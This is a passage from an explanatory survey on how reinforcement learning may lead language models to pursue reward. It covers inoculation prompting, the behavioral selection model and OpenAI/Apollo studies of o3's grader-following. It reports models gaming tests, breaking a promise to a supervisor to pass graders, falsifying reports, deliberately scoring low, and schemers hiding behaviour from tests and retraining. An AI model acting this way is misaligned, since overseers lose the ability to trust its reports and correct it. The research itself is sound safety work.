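The researchers used three maze games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, while about 1% was enough in the dish game. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method, which edits levels and is given the best possible score in each, was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

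Designers rarely know the best possible score. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's past results, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance there, so the estimates were unreliable.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not be. If holding up a card earns 1.00 and distributing the vaccine earns 0.58, an agent that distributes the vaccine has a regret of 0.42. The adversary would then train the agent on exactly those situations where holding up the card earns more.

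### Asking for the unwanted behavior

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the faulty training data and changes the instructions to match it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model only on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. Each training prompt included an instruction to write such a program, but the evaluation prompts did not. The model cheated less than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning.

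They also tested the method on a shortcut. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a high rating and all others had a low one, while the test data reversed this relation. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the test, but adding an instruction during training to rate ambiance reviews higher prevented most of the loss. Instructions about an unrelated property, such as shoe size, worked much less well. These results are averages over at least ten runs with different seeds.

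Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts contained "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. This resembles gradient starvation, with the prompt as the shortcut.

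The unwanted behavior may still appear under other prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still behaved harmfully under some harmless prompts.

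Designers also have to know about the unwanted behavior before training, and the wording of the instruction matters. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. The two papers that introduced the method tested it only in supervised fine-tuning, though Anthropic has since used it in a reinforcement-learning study of reward hacking.

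### Describing the grader

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the grader to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better grader than any the model has encountered and test whether the model's behavior improves.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Harris and colleagues gave each imaginary grader a suggestibility $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and stated it in the prompt.

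| | Model calls the answer right | Model calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The answer is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

If every value of $s$ in this range is equally likely, a model that always agrees with the user gets the same average reward as one that always judges correctly, so training can't separate the two without the description. With the description, the best policy is to accept wrong answers only when $s$ is above 1.

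In the test, the prompt described a grader with a suggestibility of zero, which the model had never encountered. Models accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time after training without descriptions, 47.6% with randomly assigned descriptions, and 21.6% with accurate ones. The last figure is an average of runs that varied widely. Of nine runs that differed only in the random seed, six learned to respond strongly to the description and three continued to agree with users too often.

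A second experiment used supervised fine-tuning on politically slanted articles. Labeling the slant accurately in training, then switching the label to "UNBIASED" at test time, raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost to the slanted training. An AI model related to the one that wrote the training articles scored the responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

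In the addition experiment, the six successful models learned to give each grader what its description implied it would reward. This is a form of *reward-seeking*, which means letting beliefs about what the grader rewards guide behavior. The method therefore lets designers direct a signal goal toward a better grader, but it doesn't replace that goal with an outcome goal. It also works only while the model's behavior depends on the description rather than on other evidence about who is grading.

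## Does training on many kinds of task favor pursuing reward?

In Harris and colleagues' experiment, the successful models learned to infer from a description what a grader would reward. Developers don't normally supply such descriptions, but they train language models on many kinds of task, each with a grader. A model might learn to check for division by zero on one task and to cite its sources on another. Neither habit helps with the other task, but working out what will score well could help with both. Training might therefore strengthen reward-seeking a little on every task, but strengthen each narrower habit only where it applies.

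AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* makes this argument briefly, saying that the strategy training reinforces most may be "try to get reinforced". It also notes, as a reason for doubt, that people and organizations don't generally end up with this goal, though drug addicts may come closest.

### Selection by consequences

Mallen and Shlegeris generalize the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an agent as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that affect what it does. As in Turner's account, these patterns grow stronger when they lead to reward. Some patterns are *motivations*, which push the agent toward actions it believes will bring about a particular result.

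To predict which motivations training will strengthen, they draw a graph of the consequences of the agent's actions. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still affects the model's behavior when people use the model. A motivation does well in training if acting on it also increases this influence, which can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent is motivated to get a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it edits the file, training doesn't strengthen the motivation, because the training algorithm doesn't use the file. If it can't edit the file, the best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, so training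 does strengthen the motivation.

Under this graph, three families of motivation can earn the highest possible reward:

- Reward-seekers pursue reward, or something very close to it in the graph.
- Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected, such as long-term power.
- Mixtures of narrow motives cover the training tasks between them.

The developers' intended goal is not on this list if the grader makes errors that an agent can exploit.

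Since the three families earn the same reward, we can't use the graph to predict which one training will produce. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior, meaning how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. How well a motivation does in training corresponds to the evidence. The starting model's habits, along with considerations of simplicity, speed and counting, correspond to the prior. They expect the prior to matter a lot because developers don't train models long enough to reach the highest possible reward.

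Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how the two factors interact. Its agent can attempt a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always works. If the agent starts out making honest attempts 10% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and otherwise failing, its average reward is 0.09. The usual policy gradient formula (probability times advantage over the average) then gives 0.071 for honest attempts and 0.009 for cheating, so honesty grows about eight times as fast. Once the agent is almost always honest, its average reward is close to 0.8 and honest attempts no longer have an advantage, but cheating still has an advantage of 0.2, so it slowly takes over if training continues. When Geodesic simulated training with small random samples, the agent in some runs started with little cheating but learned to cheat early because it happened to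 try it.

### One policy for several tasks

The argument from task diversity favors reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures of narrow motives. A model has no narrow motive yet for a new kind of task, but it may know what would earn reward. Training then strengthens whichever general motivation led it to use that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models learning general patterns of text, which help in more places than memorized passages do.

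Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to this argument in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They call their mechanism a special case of the behavioral selection model. They labeled each multiple-choice question with one of six letters, A to F, then fine-tuned a small language model to imitate a mixture of 20 policies. Each policy answered questions labeled with any of three letters and refused the rest. The model began each response by naming the policy it was using, and at first no policy dominated.

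The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, D or F. The model came to almost always use the one policy that answered questions with any of these three labels. It got about 60% of those questions right and none of the questions labeled B, C or E, even though all the questions came from the same collection.

Half of the 20 policies answer questions labeled A, half answer those labeled D, and half answer those labeled F. The model could therefore have used a different policy for each letter and earned just as much reward. Instead it settled on one, which suggests that what it learned from one letter carried over to the others, as the diversity argument requires. But the researchers had built the general policy into the model beforehand, and the tasks differed by only a single letter. Real tasks differ much more, so a model has more opportunity to treat them separately.

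### Other goals that every task shares

Reward is not the only thing that all the training tasks have in common. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that several goals close to reward are about as plausible as reward itself, and calls agents with any of these goals *fitness-seekers*. One kind wants the reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

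$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so the two goals lead to the same behavior.

A third kind wants to influence what the model does in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Mallen suggests distinguishing it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker accepts even if the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker declines because it wants to be deployed.

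*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the current episode from one that wants it for every copy of the model. If developers asked a model in a separate episode to confess to any cheating, the first kind of agent would confess when honesty earned reward, but the second might hide a trick so that other copies could keep using it. Training may never separate the two goals if episodes don't affect each other. The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would be the first kind and a 45% chance that it would want reward beyond the episode, including 25% for agents that would hide this to avoid being retrained.

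Adding tasks can therefore count against a goal that works on only some of them, but it can't distinguish between goals that work equally well on all of them, just as more rounds with the box and camera couldn't.

### How many tasks would it take?

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, turns the diversity argument into a mathematical model. Suppose we can divide a language model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those where it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability of the first kind of attempt. Let $a$ be the success rate with reward-seeking and $b$ the success rate without it, which the post calls *local skill*. If success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

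$$J=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

Training can increase all three quantities. The post represents each as a logit, such as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. A small increase in the logit of $p$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, and likewise for $a$ and $b$. Multiplying by how much each probability affects $J$ gives the gradients, which determine how fast each logit grows:

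$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{logit}(p)}=p(1-p)(a-b)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{logit}(a)}=p\,a(1-a)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{logit}(b)}=(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

In the first formula, reward-seeking becomes more common only if it helps, meaning that $a$ is greater than $b$. In the other two, the model gets better at whichever approach it uses more. Suppose the model initially seeks reward in one attempt in a thousand and succeeds twice as often in those attempts as in the others.

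| Quantity | Starting value | Starting speed of its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward-seeking, $p$ | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Success with reward-seeking, $a$ | 0.6 | 0.00024 |
| Success without it, $b$ | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Local skill grows 700 times as fast as the tendency to seek reward, so on a single task reward-seeking has almost no chance to grow. By the time local skill has also reached 0.6 and the advantage is gone, $p$ has risen only from 0.1% to about 0.10008%.

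Now suppose the model trains on $n$ equally difficult tasks at once. If learning on one task has a fraction $c$ of its full effect on each of the others, the speed on every task is multiplied by

$$1+(n-1)c$$

If reward-seeking transfers fully ($c=1$) and local skill doesn't transfer at all ($c=0$), 700 tasks make their starting speeds equal. In general, the number of tasks needed for this is

$$n=\frac{b(1-b)}{p\,(a-b)}$$

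The advantage of reward-seeking shrinks as local skill improves, so equal speeds at the start don't determine which approach wins. The table also gives the approximate number of tasks at which reward-seeking takes over if its success rate stays at 0.6.

| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Tasks for equal starting speeds | Tasks for reward-seeking to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 1,200 |
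| 0.01% | 7,000 | 12,000 |

If the model also gets better at reward-seeking by practicing it on every task, 700 tasks are enough in the middle row. In either case, if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, about ten times as many tasks are needed. This is why the threshold in *Physics of RL* is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A developer who made reward-seeking rarer before reinforcement learning could therefore lose the benefit by adding more kinds of task.

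The post also simulates up to 10,000 tasks that differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble each other, and again finds a threshold that rises as the starting probability falls. It adjusts the distances between tasks to bring the threshold into a convenient range, so the simulations don't show how many real tasks would be needed.

### Other skills transfer too

The figure of 700 tasks depends heavily on local skill not transferring. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well across tasks and isn't reward-seeking. If reward-seeking transfers with strength $c_r$ and local skill with strength $c_\ell$, training on $n$ tasks speeds up the first relative to the second by a factor of

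$$\frac{1+(n-1)c_r}{1+(n-1)c_\ell}$$

This factor can't exceed $c_r/c_\ell$, however many tasks there are. If reward-seeking transfers fully and local skill transfers with a strength of 1%, the limit is 100. Reward-seeking that starts at 0.1% needs a factor of 700, so no number of tasks would let it catch up. If it starts at 1%, it needs a factor of 70, which takes about 230 tasks instead of the 70 it would take if local skill didn't transfer at all. If both transfer equally well, adding tasks speeds up both by the same factor and favors neither.

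Arithmetic is a skill rather than a goal, but some outcome goals also apply to every task. "Do what the instructions ask" is as general as "get a high score". In the toy model, an agent with the instruction-following goal counts as using local skill, even though this goal could transfer very well. So the diversity argument gives us a reason to expect general motivations rather than narrow ones, but it doesn't favor pursuing reward over following instructions unless reward-seeking earns more. It could earn more when graders make errors or instructions are unclear, which are two ways the gap between $a$ and $b$ could arise.

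The toy model also assumes that practicing a task without seeking reward doesn't improve an AI's performance on that task when it does seek reward. This is unrealistic, since a reward-seeking AI still has to program to pass a programming test. The post acknowledges this and notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if it benefited from local skill. Another commenter objects that the toy model leaves out how hard each behavior is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on local skill, improving that skill may be easier than adding reasoning about reward. If reward-seeking replaces the need for many local skills, it would be the easier one to learn.

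### Narrow motives and untried behavior

A few narrow motives could still be enough to do well on a thousand tasks if developers use only a few kinds of reward function. *RL creates split personas* (2026) goes further, arguing that a sufficiently trained model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. A persona includes beliefs and values, so a model could cheat at programming and be honest in conversation. The post offers this as a way of thinking about existing observations and reports no new experiments.

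Training also can't strengthen a behavior the model never produces. In the toy model, all the gradients for reward-seeking are multiplied by $p$, so they are zero if $p$ is zero. Real training works from samples, which can easily miss rare behavior. If the probability of reward-seeking is 0.1%, a batch of 64 attempts at one task has about a 6% chance of including any. The same number of attempts on each of 700 tasks would include about 45 cases, so training on more tasks also makes the model more likely to try reward-seeking at all. But if the probability is one in a billion, even all 44,800 attempts would almost certainly include none.

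In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives the example of a robot that never presses its reward button. Early experience can also prevent later exploration. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that gets caught cheating a few times early in training and never tries again, even though subtler cheating would have earned more reward. They accept that their model won't be much help if each change depends heavily on earlier ones in this way.

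### Selection after training

Before deploying a model that earns a high reward, developers also test it, read its reasoning, and change the training if they dislike what they find. This can remove reward-seekers, which would accept the offer in an honest test. It could also favor agents that behave well in tests because they want to be deployed. Mallen warns in Redwood Research's post that repeatedly training away visible reward-seeking may leave influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. That outcome depends partly on whether developers keep some of their tests separate from training.

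The model also leaves out *reflection*, an AI's reasoning about what its own goals should be. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Habryka expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen thinks reward-seeking might not survive reflection, for two reasons. Concepts like reward don't apply well to many situations a powerful AI could consider. And an agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that goal for the future, so even a weak long-term goal might eventually win out.

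### What researchers have measured

The toy model needs values for the starting probability, the advantage that reward-seeking gives, and how well it transfers compared with other skills. The worked example uses assumed values, but some experiments give partial evidence about transfer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Countdown-Code*, three models were trained on a number puzzle with a loophole, and 10% to 14% of their later LeetCode programming solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

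These results show that bad habits can spread between tasks, but not that reasoning about reward caused this, because a model could instead learn something like "appearing to succeed is enough". They also don't compare the spread of cheating with the spread of ordinary skill, and the threshold depends on that comparison.

OpenAI found that its o3 model reasoned about graders more often as training went on, across a range of test environments. But OpenAI didn't vary the number of training tasks, so something other than their number could have caused the increase.

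*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would fine-tune small language models so that reward-seeking occurs at a known rate and improves performance by a known amount. They would then train the models on one task at a time and measure how much reward-seeking and local skill each carry over to the other tasks. Next, they would repeat the training on larger sets of tasks. If the diversity argument is right, reward-seeking should become dominant even from a lower starting rate when the models train on more tasks.

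## What do language models trained by reinforcement learning turn out to pursue?

The toy model of task diversity assumes that researchers can tell how often a language model seeks reward. This is hard because a reward-seeking model usually writes the same answer as one that does what its developers intended, so test scores can't distinguish them.

The model's written reasoning is a weak guide too. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down, and a model that writes about the grader may choose its action for another reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research instead changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how much the models' behavior changed to match.

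### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Stating what the grader wants in a prompt may not work, because a model may not believe a strange claim there, or may recognize it as a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model generate thousands of news articles, textbooks, memos and other documents from an imaginary world in which a certain claim is true. They then fine-tuned the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as it had learned from ordinary text in pretraining.

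The claims concerned three style choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let them stop the program. Neither option is the correct one in any of the three, so a model that changes its style after learning what somebody prefers is probably following that preference. The documents described only preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, because the model might have copied such an example.

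The documents in early experiments described only one party's preference, and the results were uninformative. For example, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European Union law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its users might write comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, because it assumes that users like them too.

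Højmark and colleagues solved this problem by setting the grader against another party and training two copies of the model.

| | The grader prefers | OpenAI's leadership prefers |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Comprehensions | For-loops |
| Second copy | For-loops | Comprehensions |

The first copy will write comprehensions more often than the second if the model follows the grader, less often if it follows the leadership, and equally often if it ignores both. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each party, and the two halves had almost the same amount of text. The researchers also treated users of AI coding tools and the invented EU law as opposing parties, and they expected the law to matter least.

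Take one feature, such as comprehensions. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs that have it from the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ the share from the copy that learned that the other party does. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Each of the two terms is a log-odds, which corrects for features that are already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes 95% of the time, a new belief can raise that by at most five percentage points. A rise from 95% to 98% increases the log-odds by 0.95, more than twice the 0.41 increase from 50% to 60%. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to each count.

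### Checking the method on planted goals

To test the method, the researchers needed models whose goals they already knew, so they made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They prompted the original model to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership in tasks where the three disagreed. They kept the runs where it complied and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the model for each party on roughly 7,000 of these runs.

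On a set of 100 short Python problems, every gap favored the party that the model had learned to please. When the documents described the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. Results were mostly similar on three longer evaluations, except that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users on all three.

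Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the user-pleasing model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, so training it to please users had to overcome an existing tendency, and this seems to have worked less well than training the other two models. When asked directly whom it optimized for, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time and the leadership-pleasing model named leadership 94% of the time. The user-pleasing model had still moved toward users on all four evaluations, compared with the original model.

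The method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party a model favors overall, because one set of documents might be more convincing than another, which would shift every gap in the same direction. This matters less when comparing two versions of one model that learned from the same documents.

The fine-tuning also weakens the preference it is meant to measure. In new conflicts between the three parties, the planted models acted for the intended party 67% to 72% of the time before fine-tuning on the documents and 37% to 46% of the time afterward. They still acted for that party about three times as often as for either of the others.

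### Four stages of o3's training

Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the reinforcement learning that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. They used 14 coding evaluations, ten of which also presented a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a safety report. In those ten, they counted only the code's style.

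The average gap in the grader's favor across the 14 evaluations grew during training, no matter which party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Parties | All 14 evaluations | Short Python problems | Ethical dilemmas | Longer programming exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
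| Grader and users | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Users and EU law | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

These probabilities measure confidence that a gap grew, not how much it grew. The gap between users and EU law, for example, very probably grew, but only a little. The results also vary a lot between evaluations, and on the ethical dilemmas the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the trend was weaker in some evaluations, though the models may have thought of the documents less often in those.

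### Honesty that depends on the grader

Choosing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task above all else, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

In the test, the model has to write code with an editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy did so in about 300 attempts.

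| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership demands honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership demands finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two copies' odds of breaking the promise differed by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished, so obedience to the developer can't explain its honesty.

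Before any fine-tuning on documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore made little difference, as we would expect if the model already assumed this. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make a model more honest whichever party they favor.

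In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it should make the promise and break it. In a second test, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

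### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models it had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any code that passed the tests, and both models learned to interfere with the tests instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so these models are a more independent check than the ones with planted goals.

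On the short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b is consistent with Redwood's impression that the training had a stronger effect on that model. The documents didn't mention any of the tricks the models had learned, so a habit of using those tricks wouldn't explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader.

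Comparing the two families is less informative than the comparisons within each. All the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be irrelevant to a model from another company. On the promise-breaking task, some of Kimi's gaps were small or favored the other party, partly because Kimi almost never wrote the kind of error handling the researchers counted.

Two earlier studies support the link between rewards and broader behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) also used synthetic documents to teach a model what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model generalized from this to behaving in the ways reward models prefer. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for cheating can also make it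 behave badly in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to take a shortcut, partly prevents this because taking the shortcut no longer goes against the model's instructions. Anthropic has since written that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more often only because it remembers the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could accurately state the preferences in the documents, but the later ones mentioned them more often while working. In the longest fifth of responses to the ten tasks with a moral choice, the last checkpoint mentioned one of these preferences about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the first.

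Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opposing party. This supports their conclusion, but it relies on very little data. The restriction left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's responses on each of the ten tasks, and only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had any usable responses at both checkpoints.

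On the four evaluations where the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the models often consider only the grader's preferences, rather than because they compare both parties' preferences and choose the grader's.

The researchers argue that what a model remembers depends partly on what it pursues. After learning from documents in which the leadership's preferences conflicted with EU law's, the leadership-pleasing model correctly recalled the law's preference only 27% of the time. In some of its wrong answers, it stated both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's as its answer. When the researchers retrained it on the EU documents alone, it recalled the law's preference every time.

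Several simpler explanations fit the results less well. The trend remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length, and when they used ordinary percentages instead of log-odds. When asked to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores than the early one, but the drop was similar for every party. In a search of about 80,000 responses, the researchers found only one in which a model seemed to suspect the information was a trick, though models could have had doubts they didn't write down.

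A model that has become a better programmer might think of graders more often without caring more about reward, because graders have more to do with programming than users or executives do. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that experiment.

Each percentage also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, its use of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. A small gap on a new model would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably.

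### When the prompt describes the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, stating the preferences in the prompt. It worked on models they had instructed to please a particular party, and with it they found that both the early and late checkpoints of o3 followed the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the project, gives an example in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

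However, the tests that used prompts did not show reward-seeking increasing during training. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users grew from 56 to 69 points, but its advantage over the leadership stayed at about 50. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the gaps were larger at the early checkpoint. In five other tests that used prompts, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

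The researchers' explanation is that the later checkpoint more often reasons about whether it is in a test, which makes its choices hard to interpret. Results can also change sharply with the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.5, a later model that had been through safety training, favored the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. When the researchers added a line that tends to make models reason about the purpose of a task, these gaps became −5 and −9.

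This is a plausible reason to prefer the documents, but part of the argument is circular. Højmark and colleagues count the prompts as a failure partly because they didn't show the increase that the researchers expected, so that expectation can't also confirm the result from the documents. The models that Redwood trained provide better support, because the change measured in them agreed with an outside team's observations. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce any gap that depends on a prompt. One test with prompts did find an increase. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model came to favor hints about reward over direct instructions as its reinforcement learning continued.

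### What models write about their graders

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied the same o3 training run by reading the model's reasoning, and published their results on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model given an impossible coding problem might reason about whether hidden tests will catch a workaround. A model that metagames may still ignore the grader when it acts, so metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking.

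Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and ability. The share of responses containing the narrower thought "this is a test of alignment" rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The model's reasoning also depended on the consequences of its score. In one test, a high score on a set of questions would prevent the model's deployment, and the model reasoned about evaluation more and more as training went on. This increase disappeared when Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the rule so that a low score would prevent deployment.

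They then compared the last of these checkpoints with the released o3, which had also received alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model learning to be honest or learning to stop writing about oversight. In the second row, both rates rose. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. It was much rarer in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

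The late checkpoint often took misaligned actions in these tests, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the broader change that MacDiarmid and colleagues describe, and saw no misaligned behavior when they ran some of the same evaluations. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in o3's training environments over this period. A model can therefore become more sensitive to its grader without learning to cheat often or becoming generally malicious.

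### Awareness that stays out of the written reasoning

Models can also reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training, was lower in deployment, and was more common in some coding environments than others. A summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026) puts it at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, with 6% actively exploitative.

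These figures show that a model represents its grader, but not that the grader guides its behavior. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to showing that it does. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. The model had apparently been using this representation to earn reward, although suppressing internal activity can also disrupt other abilities.

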